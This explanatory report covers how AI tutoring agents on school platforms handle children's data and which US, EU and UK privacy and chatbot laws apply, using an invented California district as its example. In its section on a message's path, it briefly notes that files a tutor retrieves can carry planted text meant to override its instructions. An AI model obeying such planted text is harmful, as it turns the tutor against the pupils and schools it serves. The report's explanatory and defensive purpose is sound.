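# Children's data privacy and content safety for AI agents on learning platforms

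## How an AI agent on a learning platform handles a child's data and questions

An AI agent on a learning platform is a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, connected to memory, files or tools so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A pupil can ask the agent to explain long division. The agent can also open the worksheet the teacher assigned, look up which problems the pupil got wrong last week and set three more. Schools license such agents as tutors and writing coaches, and most of the users are under 18, so schools and parents want to know where the things children type end up and what the software may write back. Pupils often do not know where their conversations go, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026). The report appeared just after New York City and Los Angeles had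 paused student use of AI for a year.

This section uses the invented example of a California school district that licenses a maths and writing tutor for 10,000 pupils aged 9 to 16. Of these, 4,000 are under 13, the age at which the main US law on children's online privacy, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), stops applying. The pupils send 200,000 messages a day, an average of 20 each. If the younger pupils write as often as the older ones, 80,000 of those messages come from children under 13. The numbers are also invented, and they are round to make it easier to see what a small error rate means at the scale of a school system.

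### The parts of the agent

The language model takes in text and produces text, and on its own it keeps nothing from one request to the next. When the tutor seems to know a child, it is because other software has fetched text about her and placed it before her question.

Some of that text is the system prompt, the standing instructions to act as a maths tutor, give hints before answers and keep to suitable subjects. Some comes from persistent memory, which stores notes from past conversations for use in later ones, and some from files such as worksheets and textbook chapters. Tools let the agent act outside the conversation, for instance by running a calculation, searching the web or posting a comment on an essay. Content filters check the child's message before the model receives it or the model's answer before the child sees it, and logs record what happened.

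Even simple school chatbots have most of these parts. *EduWild* (2026) collects 217 chatbots that educators built on a platform called Playlab. Each chatbot's record includes the educator's instructions, the chosen model, reference files, any questions the pupil answers before the chat starts, and the enabled tools. The conversation records include every message with its time and attachments. About 12% of the 900 conversations with end users ran over more than one session, so the platform had to store the earlier part of those conversations.

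### The path of one message

Suppose a 10-year-old in the district opens the tutor on a school laptop and types, "how do i do 3/8 + 1/4. i wasnt there monday bc we moved to my grandmas and now my stomach hurts every day before school".

The first copy of a child's message may stay on the laptop, in the browser or in the district's monitoring software. The browser sends the message, with an internet address and a session identifier, to the platform provider, the company that offers the tutor. The provider's web server normally logs the request. The platform then checks the login against the school roster, which links the message to the child's name, grade and class even if the message contained no name. The conversation database stores it under that account.

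An input filter comes next, the first point where the platform's software can stop something. It can block abuse, remove a phone number or flag a sign of danger for a person to read. If the platform provider rents the filter from another company, that company also gets a copy of the message. A filter that looks only for forbidden content will pass this message, which contains none. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) describes a similar but graver case, in which a child asks for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. Child-protection researchers have long observed that children reveal harm indirectly like this. The paper's researchers ran five probes across six consumer chat products. No response met the standard that child interviewers apply to a partial disclosure,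 and the products recognised a problem only when the disclosure was explicit and about somebody else. Five probes are few, and a school tutor may have filters that consumer products lack, but the result is still a good reason to check incoming messages for more than bad language.

The platform's software now assembles the full prompt. The child wrote about 25 words, but the prompt may run to thousands because it also includes the instructions, earlier messages, memory notes and passages from the fractions worksheet. To find those passages, the software usually converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for files with similar numbers. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) points out that personal data can linger in embeddings and caches (temporary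 copies kept for speed), where it is harder to delete on request than in an ordinary database. The added material can also cause harm even when the child's question is harmless. A file may contain an unsuitable passage, or text that someone planted to override the tutor's instructions (prompt injection). A memory note may be wrong, or may describe a brother who used the same login.

The prompt then goes to the model provider, the company whose language model the platform provider uses, and its servers generate an answer. The model provider may keep a copy of the exchange for a while to check for misuse, unless the contract requires zero data retention, which means it does not store prompts and answers beyond the session. This requirement applies only to the model provider, so the platform provider can still keep the exchange in its own database. Most harmful content would originate when the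 model generates its answer. The model can give a wrong method, make a remark unfit for a 10-year-old, or be too warm in inviting the child to say more about home. Its training and the tutor's instructions make such answers less likely but do not rule them out.

Sometimes the model outputs a request to use a tool, for example to look up Monday's assignment. The platform's own code carries out the request, so firm limits belong in that code. Code without permission to send email will not send any, whatever the model generates. Each tool call leaves data in another system's log, and each result adds new text to the prompt. A web search can add any text on the page it retrieves.

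An output filter makes the last automatic check. Many chat products display an answer word by word as the model generates it, so a filter that checks only the finished answer runs after the child has read the beginning. The platform provider has to either delay the answer briefly until it has been checked or check it in pieces.

The platform keeps copying data from the exchange after the child has read that 3/8 + 2/8 = 5/8. The database stores the answer, and a background process may write a memory note, perhaps "missed fractions lesson, lives with grandmother", which could appear in prompts months later. The teacher's dashboard may show the topic, an alert may reach a counsellor, and the nightly backup duplicates most of this data. One question about fractions can leave traces in ten places: the laptop, the web log, the database, the filter company, the embedding cache, the model provider,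 the tools, the memory store, the dashboard and the backup.

### Who decides, and who follows instructions

The child supplies the information, often without meaning to. A parent may have to give permission for its use, and may be entitled to see or delete it. The school district picks the product and shares the student roster. The platform provider runs the tutor, the model provider generates the answers, and subcontractors handle hosting, filtering, analytics and email.

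European data protection law distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle the data on a controller's instructions. US laws use other labels, but the distinction is useful anywhere because it shows whom a parent should ask and who is responsible for misuse. In the example, the district is the controller for tutoring, the platform provider is its processor, and the model provider and hosting company are processors further down the chain.

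These roles depend on what a company does with the data, regardless of which role the contract assigns it. If the platform provider decides to use the pupils' essays to train a grading product for other customers, it acts as a controller for that purpose, because it chose the purpose itself.

If a pupil goes home and opens a general chatbot on a personal account, the provider's consumer terms apply instead of the school contract, even if the model is the same. The district has no part in that conversation. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of six developers' privacy policies, found that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI allowed accounts for users aged 13 to 18, while Amazon and Anthropic did not. However, Anthropic did not verify age when someone opened an account.

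### What counts as personal information

Personal information is data that identifies a person or can be linked to one. Addae and colleagues summarise COPPA's definition as covering names, addresses, email addresses, location, screen names, photographs, voice recordings and any persistent identifier that can be used to recognise a user over time. The 10-year-old's message is still personal information after her name is replaced with a code, because the platform provider holds the list that connects codes to pupils.

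Chat text is harder to handle than a form with fixed fields because nobody can predict what it will contain. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examined the chat histories of ChatGPT users. A language model checked about 1.24 million messages and found personal information in 34.5% of them, much of it in everyday requests for help. Users kept revealing it after their first conversation. These were general users, and pupils doing fractions probably reveal less, but even a tenth of that rate would give the example district about 6,900 such messages a day.

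### How many pupils use AI, and for what

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media, surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The survey found that 86% used AI in some form and 38% had used AI learning tools such as the AI tutor Khanmigo. Among 9-to-12-year-olds who used AI, 47% did so on a school device.

The survey gives the purposes of use as shares of children who use AI. Multiplying them by the share who use it at all, 81% in the youngest group and 92% in the oldest, gives approximate shares of all children:

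| Has used AI for | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with schoolwork | 60% | 81% | 86% |
| Information or advice about health or body | 34% | 53% | 69% |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 23% | 35% | 44% |

If the example district matched the national sample, about 940 of its 4,000 pupils under 13 would have discussed feelings or personal problems with some AI product. Not all of them would have used the maths tutor for this, but its designers should expect that some pupils will.

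Other surveys also show that schoolwork use is common and growing. The research organisation RAND found that the share of middle schoolers using AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% between May and December 2025, and the share of high schoolers from 49% to 63%, according to K-12 Dive. The Pew Research Center found that 54% of teens aged 13 to 17 used chatbots for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). Pew's 2024 figure was 26%, but it covered only ChatGPT, so part of the rise comes from the broader question.

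Estimates of how many young people use chatbots for personal advice vary much more. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12% of teenagers had got emotional support from a chatbot. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on a *JAMA Pediatrics* study by McBain and colleagues, in which 19.2% of 12-to-21-year-olds had sought help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The highest of these estimates is in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), which describes a survey of 5,500 pupils by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or comfort.

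Much of the spread comes from wording, since "discussing your feelings" covers far more than "emotional support". The JED figure also has a sampling problem, because the pupils came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, as The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows. For planning, a fair estimate is between one pupil in eight and one in three.

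### Why children need more protection than adults

There is better evidence that design can draw information out of a child than for the common claim that children disclose more than adults, and younger children most of all. Adults also reveal a great deal, as the ChatGPT histories show, and in the table above the older groups more often take their feelings to AI. In *Better Data from AI Users*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) tested prototype smart speakers with children at home and found that children revealed more when the speaker made remarks about itself or invited the child to join in. The experiment did not compare children with adults, but it is relevant to tutoring because a good tutor asks follow-up questions all the time. Addae and colleagues single out prompts such as "Tell me more" as a way of getting children to say more than they otherwise would.

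Children are also worse than adults at recognising AI-generated content, though adults are not very good at it either. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) asked 37 children aged 6 to 10 whether texts and pictures came from a person or from AI. The children were right 49% of the time, no better than chance, while 49 adults were right 59% of the time. The sample was small and mostly well off. A pupil using an AI tutor already knows that it is a machine, so this skill matters less than whether she checks what it tells her.

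Evidence is mixed on how well children judge what an AI tells them. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* suggests that children may examine a voice assistant's explanation less critically than a teacher's. Misplaced trust does not necessarily decline with age. In *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, children of 7 and 8 trusted the device on factual matters more than children of 4 and 5. That may be sensible with a reliable device, but less so with a language model that can state a falsehood fluently. In the Common Sense survey, 42% of children believed that AI can tell true things from false ones, and only 35% knew that it cannot.

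A child can know that the tutor is a machine and still treat it as a companion. Nearly all the children in Langer and colleagues' study understood that the AI was not alive. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and found that children held both attitudes at once. Help that adapts to the learner was one of the features that encouraged them to see a chatbot as human. This is a problem for a tutor because the district is paying for that adaptive help.

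The claim that children cannot weigh long-term consequences rests mostly on general developmental theory. Jayathilake and Ma use the psychologist Jean Piaget's account, in which children between about 6 and 12 reason well about concrete things and develop abstract reasoning from about 12. The risk that someone might infer something about a child from a company's server log eight years later is very abstract. Survey answers are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. In the Common Sense survey, 71% of children said that chatbots might use what they type for training, but only 24% were sure, and even children who know this may not be able to judge what it could mean later.

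*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a set of child-safety tests for language models, notes that children's conversations with these models are usually private and hard for caregivers to supervise. In the Common Sense survey, 17% of children who had used chatbots had been shown something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of those children told a trusted adult the last time it happened, so a platform provider that relies on complaints will miss most of its failures.

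## Which United States laws apply

An AI tutor in an American school can come under several laws at once. Federal law covers young children's online data and school records, most states have student-privacy laws of their own, and since 2025 states have also been passing laws on chatbots. Four questions settle most of what applies:

1. How old is the child? Under 13, COPPA applies to any commercial provider. From 13 to 17 it does not, but the newer chatbot laws generally protect everyone under 18.
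2. Did a school or a family supply the tool? If a school did, the federal law on education records (FERPA) and state student-privacy laws apply. If a family did, those laws drop out and the provider deals with the parent directly.
3. In which state does the child use it? A provider that sells in several states has to meet the rules of each.
4. What can the product do? If it can hold an open-ended conversation and remember the child, a chatbot law may apply even though the company sells it as a tutor.

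The 10-year-old who wrote about fractions and her stomach ache is under 13, uses a school account, lives in California and is talking to software with a memory. COPPA, FERPA and California's student-privacy laws all apply to her message. Adam's Law, the state's 2026 act on chatbots and children, may also apply. If she typed the same words into a general chatbot at home, FERPA and the student-privacy laws would not apply, and there would be much less doubt that Adam's Law did.

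### COPPA and its 2025 amendments

COPPA and the rule the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces under it apply to commercial websites and online services that collect personal information from children under 13. They do not cover school districts, which are not commercial operators, or most non-profits. In the example, the platform provider is therefore responsible for complying, even though the district chose the product and may in some cases consent on parents' behalf.

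According to the law firm Davis Polk, the rule covers a service if it is directed to children or if its operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child. Recent settlements illustrate both conditions. Disney agreed to pay $10 million over data from children who watched child-directed videos on YouTube. The game developer Cognosphere agreed to pay $20 million, partly over an allegation that it took no corrective action after learning that specific users were children.

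The provider of an AI tutor used in schools will rarely be able to claim that it doesn't know its users' ages. The roster gives each pupil's grade and often a date of birth, so the provider knows which 4,000 of its users are under 13.

The rule's treatment of the other 6,000 pupils, aged 13 or over, is less clear. The amended rule defines a "mixed audience" service as one directed to children, but not as its primary audience. Such a service has to find out whether a user is a child before it collects personal information, with narrow exceptions, and can then treat older users differently. A service aimed primarily at children has to treat every user as a child. To distinguish the two, the FTC looks at evidence such as marketing plans, what the company tells customers, reviews, and the ages of users on similar services. The rule sets no percentage at which a service changes category. A provider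 with 40% of its users under 13 has a fair claim to be mixed-audience, but a sales brochure about elementary classrooms would weaken it. Giving all 10,000 pupils the under-13 data protections avoids a dispute over the category and means that no pupil loses those protections on turning 13.

The FTC published the amendments on 22 April 2025 and they took effect on 23 June 2025, but most operators had until 22 April 2026 to comply. The amendments tightened the rules on consent, security and retention, and clarified their scope. A contract or privacy notice that a district signed before April 2026 may therefore describe practices that are no longer lawful.

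### FERPA and state student-privacy laws

FERPA, enacted in 1974, applies to schools and districts that receive money from the US Department of Education, including nearly all public schools and few private ones. It covers education records, which are records that relate directly to a student and that the school or a party acting for it maintains. A chat log stored under a student's account on the district's behalf fits this definition well. Parents may inspect these records and ask the school to correct them, and the school generally needs written consent to disclose them. These rights pass to the student at 18.

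FERPA's "school official" exception lets districts share student records with outside software companies without parental consent. The company must perform a service that the school would otherwise use employees for, have a legitimate educational interest in the records, and remain under the school's direct control in how it uses and keeps them. It may not pass the records on or use them for other purposes. A provider that uses pupils' essays to train a grading product for other customers would have trouble meeting that last condition.

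FERPA is weak on enforcement. It binds the school, and its main penalty is the loss of federal funds. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue to enforce FERPA's limits on disclosure. If a company misuses records, the Department of Education can bar the school from giving it more for at least five years, which is a threat to a company that sells only to schools.

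States have filled some of the gap, either by regulating the company directly or by specifying what the school's contract must contain. California does both. Its Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, in force since January 2016, applies to services designed and marketed for school use, if the company knows that this is their main use. These companies may not sell pupils' information, use it to target advertising, or build profiles of pupils for non-school purposes. The act excludes general-audience products, so it does not protect a pupil who does homework on a consumer chatbot. Section 49073.1 of the state's Education Code governs the contract, which must, among other things, keep pupil records under the district's control.

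New York's Education Law 2-d, passed in 2014, combines the two approaches in one statute. It prohibits schools and their contractors from selling pupils' personal information or using it for marketing. Each district must publish a parents' bill of rights on data and include it in its contracts, and each contractor must have a security and privacy plan. The protections resemble California's, but a provider cannot reuse its California contract unchanged, because New York requires additional documents.

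All these laws predate the use of language models in classrooms. They cover who holds a child's data and why, but barely cover what software may write to the child, while the chatbot laws cover both.

### Is a school tutor a companion chatbot?

California was among the first states to regulate companion chatbots, with SB 243 of 2025. Adam's Law (SB 1119) reuses that bill's definition. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a product counts as a companion chatbot only if it meets every part of the definition and does not fall under any of three exclusions.

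The tutor is clearly an artificial intelligence system with a natural language interface. It also gives "adaptive, human-like responses", because it adjusts its hints to the pupil and writes in ordinary sentences.

A provider would dispute the next part, whether the system is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This wording covers what the system can do, regardless of the company's purpose. In *Adam's Law*, a law firm's analysis, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that a product need not be designed for companionship if it can meet social needs when a user prompts it to. In *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise counts general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots. A tutor that runs on a general model has much of the same ability. If a lonely 12-year-old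 asks it to chat about her day and it does so warmly, the provider will find it hard to argue that it lacks the capability.

After the word "including", the definition names two features: human-like traits and the ability to keep up a relationship over repeated conversations. A tutor that has a name, writes "I" and stores the note "lives with grandmother" has both. A tutor that starts afresh each session has a better case for falling outside the definition, but lawyers differ on how much better. Eichen and Leong treat the ability to recall past interactions as necessary. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that SB 243, unlike a New York law of 2025, never mentions retaining a user's history, which makes it slightly broader. Because of the word "including", a court could also treat the two features as examples. On that reading, switching off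 memory would help the provider, but the tutor could still fall under the definition.

Two of the exclusions, for video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants, are irrelevant to a tutor. The third covers a bot used only for customer service, a business's operations, "productivity and analysis related to source information", internal research or technical assistance. A provider could argue that a tool that only comments on uploaded essays is analysing source information. That argument is weak for a tutor that converses, because the bot must be "used only" for the listed purposes and a sizeable minority of children take personal problems to AI products.

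A tutor with memory and a persona probably meets the definition, while one that is limited to the worksheet, has no persona and stores nothing between sessions probably does not. Most products on sale are somewhere in between. TechNet, a technology trade group that wanted changes to the bill, also reads the definition as broad. The committee analysis quotes the group's complaint that the rules would cover general assistants used by a 17-year-old for school work.

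### The exemption that names colleges but not schools

Adam's Law places duties on the "operator", a person who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. The enacted text, as published by CalMatters (2026), excludes postsecondary institutions that offer a chatbot exclusively for use in educational settings and entities that offer one exclusively to their own personnel for work. The second exclusion would cover a lesson-planning assistant for the district's teachers. The text has no exemption for primary or secondary schools.

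Courts usually infer that a legislature that lists one exemption meant not to exempt similar cases. The bill's history supports that inference. The version the committee analysed in July already exempted colleges, and the Los Angeles school district and the Alameda County Office of Education were on record as supporters of the bill, so legislators are unlikely to have overlooked schools. Yet the final amendments did not extend the exemption to schools.

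The memory clause in Adam's Law also suggests that the law covers at least some educational products for children. Persistent memory is off by default for children, but the law does not count information needed to "enable user preferences, including, but not limited to, educational settings" as persistent memory. Legislators would have had little reason to mention education if the law excluded every educational product for children. But "educational settings" is badly ambiguous. It could mean classrooms or options in a menu, such as the pupil's grade level, so relying on the phrase to store a child's learning history would be rash.

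A district could also argue that it is not itself an operator. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" open to suit under the state's False Claims Act, although the operators of charter schools were. A court might read "person" in Adam's Law the same way. That would protect the district but not the company that sells it the tutor, because a company is a person on any reading. Even the college exemption covers only the institution and does not mention the vendor.

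The law leaves open whether a given tutor meets the definition, whether a public district can be an operator, and how much a tutor may remember for teaching purposes. A negligent violation carries a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per affected child, so one wrong default setting for all 10,000 pupils could in theory cost $50 million. Until a court or the legislature settles these questions, a provider whose tutor has a memory or a persona should assume that the law applies.

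SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires operators to tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexual content. Adam's Law repeals those three rules on 1 January 2027, but most of its replacements start only on 1 July 2027. On the plain wording, the rules specific to minors lapse for six months, though operators must still have a protocol on suicide and self-harm for all users. A district can close the gap by writing the old rules into its contract. The duty under Adam's Law to determine users' ages or protect everyone starts on 1 January 2027.

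### New York and Colorado

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is broader. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes a definition that covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition does not require a system to meet users' social needs, so nearly any AI tutor would fit it. News reports nevertheless describe S9051B as a law on companion chatbots.

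The law exempts chatbots offered solely for customer service, for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", or for internal business use. Tutoring is not on the list. Even if a court accepted tutoring as a kind of research or technical assistance, the exemption covers only a chatbot that "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Few products built on a general language model could meet that condition. The condition also conflicts with safety, because a tutor restricted to fractions could not respond to a child who mentions being hurt at home.

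New York's definition is wide, but its requirements are narrower than California's. California requires a covered operator to carry out risk assessments, configure default settings and provide parental controls, while New York prohibits twelve categories of features for minors and for users whose age the company has not checked. A tutor with none of those features may operate freely, but some of the categories come close to ordinary teaching. The law firm Fox Rothschild, summarising the bill before the governor signed it, listed outputs that state or imply a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure, which might include "I'm your maths tutor". The Future of Privacy Forum analyst Justine Gluck told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that it was unclear where normal responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

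The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, nine weeks after signing, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* includes a section on rulemaking, so regulations may clarify how the law applies to schools, though probably not before it takes effect.

Business groups had raised the school problem beforehand. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version of the bill, the Business Council of New York State warned that poorer pupils who use AI in place of private tutors would lose most if companies withdrew their tools. This is an opponent's prediction, and companies could redesign their tools instead. Withdrawal is most plausible for small providers, which may find it cheaper to leave the state.

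According to Eichen and Leong, Colorado's 2026 law requires any publicly available conversational AI service to estimate its users' ages. The provider of a tutor that only enrolled pupils can open could reasonably argue that the tutor is not publicly available. The state's attorney general released draft regulations in August 2026, so a provider should check the final rules, the start date and the exemptions before selling there.

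### Other states, Congress and federal override

LaCasse reports that by July 2026, twelve states, including California and New York, had passed some form of consumer chatbot safety law, with Hawaii the latest. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. The enacted laws matter more to providers, but both numbers suggest that a product that narrowly falls outside today's definitions will probably fall under a new one soon.

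Congress has not produced a national standard. The best-known proposal is the CHATBOT Act, a bill by senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat. It would require AI companies to build "family accounts" that let parents control how children use chatbots (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, April 2026). In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the bill would impose one form of parental supervision on every household with a teenager. In late October, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

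Providers sometimes hope the federal government will override state laws, but a president cannot repeal them by executive order. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and his executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave child-safety laws in place. Advocates are wary of a weak national standard. In Axios' *AI+ Government*, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media calls it "a nonstarter" to pass a mediocre federal law that overrides state laws.

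COPPA overrides inconsistent state rules on children's data. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *Jones v. Google* (2022) that claims may proceed under state laws that prohibit the same conduct as COPPA. A provider should therefore not expect COPPA to shield it from California's laws.

The First Amendment is a more serious threat to the chatbot laws. Courts have blocked several state laws on children's online safety as restrictions on speech, but they have not resolved whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The committee analysis argues that output no human chose deserves less protection, and it cites a Florida judge who in 2025 refused to dismiss, on free-speech grounds, a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI. One trial judge's ruling is weak support, and the case later settled. Still, a provider that ignores the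 laws in the hope that a court will strike them down is taking a large risk to avoid a few design changes.

### The dispute over exemptions

Much of the lobbying concerns which products the laws exempt. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All resembled a law Oregon had just passed, and all but Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots within another service. Critics said this could let companies such as Google and Meta escape the rules, since they build chatbots into products people already use. Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. By September, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that some states had enacted laws that would exempt most popular chatbots.

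The similar wording suggests coordination but does not show who wrote what. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had seen no model bill and that Google had simply been consistent in its requests. The industry also objects on substantive grounds to another clause in these bills, which sets out when a company must treat a user as a minor. Hawaii's bill set the standard at "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and the Chamber of Progress argued that this could force companies to verify ages or gather too much data on how people use their products. Bagchi said that any way of verifying that a user is a minor invades privacy. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* favours federal rules requiring notices that chatbots are not sentient and banning gamified rewards for minors. These protections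 are real but narrower than California's or New York's.

In California, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, but dropped it after child-safety groups objected to its contents and to a company's role in writing it. According to the committee analysis, the bill that became Adam's Law built on that measure's framework.

Critics of the exemption for embedded chatbots may have overlooked how much it matters for schools. A maths tutor inside a learning platform is also an embedded chatbot, so a state law with this exemption may exclude it along with the consumer products. A school district in that state would then have to secure the same protections by contract.

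### The laws for the example district

| Law | Pupils affected | Does it apply? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | 4,000 under 13; all 10,000 if the tutor is aimed primarily at children | Yes, to a commercial platform provider | Compliance with the amended rule due since 22 April 2026 |
| FERPA | All 10,000 | Yes; it binds the district, which must control the provider | In force since 1974 |
| California student-privacy laws | All 10,000 | Yes, to the provider and to the contract | Already in force |
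| SB 243 | All 10,000 | Probably, if the tutor has a memory or a persona | Since 1 January 2026; its rules for minors end on 1 January 2027 |
| Adam's Law | All 10,000 | Probably for the provider on the same test; uncertain for the district | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 |
| New York S9051B | None, unless the provider also sells in New York | There, almost certainly | 1 January 2027 |
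| Colorado's 2026 law | None, unless the provider also sells in Colorado | There, doubtful for a tutor behind a school login | Check the statute and final rules |

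## Which laws apply outside the United States

If the company behind the California tutor starts selling it to schools in Dublin, Manchester and Melbourne, its COPPA paperwork will help less than it might expect. European privacy law protects people of every age, so pupils keep its protection when they turn 13, and it binds schools as well as companies. It also applies to a company with no office in Europe if the company offers a service to people there.

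### Data protection in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a legal basis for every use of personal information. Its provisions on children are scattered through the text. The best known, Article 8, applies when a company offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent as its legal basis. A parent must then give that consent if the child is below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. A public school in Dublin would normally rely on its legal task of teaching instead of consent, so Article 8 matters mostly when a company sells an AI tutor to families.

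Other provisions apply whatever the legal basis. A privacy notice for children must use language that a child can understand. Under the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory text that guides courts, children merit specific protection against marketing and profiling, and fully automated decisions with serious effects should not be made about them. A school should therefore not let the tutor decide by itself who moves to a lower maths set.

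The GDPR is also stricter about sensitive information that children disclose. The 10-year-old's remark about her stomach aches is arguably health data, which nobody may process unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The company cannot stop children from typing such things, but it can avoid saving them as memory notes. Fines under the GDPR run up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

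### The AI Act: one ban and one delayed set of duties

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm, so the European Commission's guidelines on the ban exclude software that judges mood from the words of a text. The ban would allow a filter that picked up "my stomach hurts every day", but not a voice version of the tutor that judged from a pupil's tone whether she was bored, even if it did so only to choose an easier problem.

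The Act also lists high-risk uses in its Annex III. Four are in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. Evaluating learning outcomes includes evaluation used to steer a pupil's learning, and a tutor that looks up which problems a pupil got wrong and then sets three more comes very close to that. The Act makes an exception for minor and preparatory tasks, but not for systems that profile people, and an adaptive tutor profiles every pupil. The company in the example should therefore assume that its tutor is on the list, though a tool that only answers questions has a good case for staying off it.

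The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, make human oversight possible and assess its conformity with the Act before selling it. Schools that use the system must assign competent staff to oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that EU governments gave final approval in June to amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for educational systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

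One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU only gave itself more time. That criticism is fair about the substance of the duties, but the extra time is useful to providers that have no standards to build to. The amendments did not postpone the ban on emotion recognition or the duty, in force since August 2026, to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

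### Do the Digital Services Act guidelines reach a tutor?

Article 28 of the European Union's Digital Services Act usually does not apply to AI tutors. It requires online platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to do this, for example by making children's accounts private by default and switching off features that encourage excessive use. Much of this advice would also suit AI tutors.

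However, the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public. A pupil's private conversation with a language model goes to nobody else, and a class page is not public if a teacher decides who may join. The service would become an online platform if the company added a gallery where any visitor could read pupils' stories, but the Act exempts small companies from Article 28. The guidelines have more effect on chatbots inside social networks, which many of the same pupils use at home.

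### The United Kingdom's Children's Code

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since added more rules for children to it than the EU has. The Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, sets 15 standards for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, enforces it.

Under the ICO's guidance, the code covers a tutor bought by a school if the provider is a controller, but not if the provider is a processor that serves only the school's educational purposes. Atabey, Hooper and colleagues, in *A step towards clarity*, welcomed the ICO's reliance on evidence of control to tell the two apart.

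Several of the standards directly affect AI agents. The provider must treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration and assess the risks to children's data before launch. It must set privacy to high by default and collect only the data needed for the part of the service the child is using, so a pupil practising fractions should not have to switch on a microphone. It must not share children's data without a compelling reason, which affects its choice of filtering and analytics companies. Profiling must be off by default unless the provider can justify it. The provider of an adaptive tutor can probably justify recording a pupil's wrong answers, but not their family circumstances.

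The standard on nudge techniques prohibits design that leads children to give up more data than they need to. A tutor that responds to a child's remark about home with "Tell me more" risks breaching it. If parents or teachers can read the chats, the standard on parental controls requires an obvious sign to the child that someone is monitoring her.

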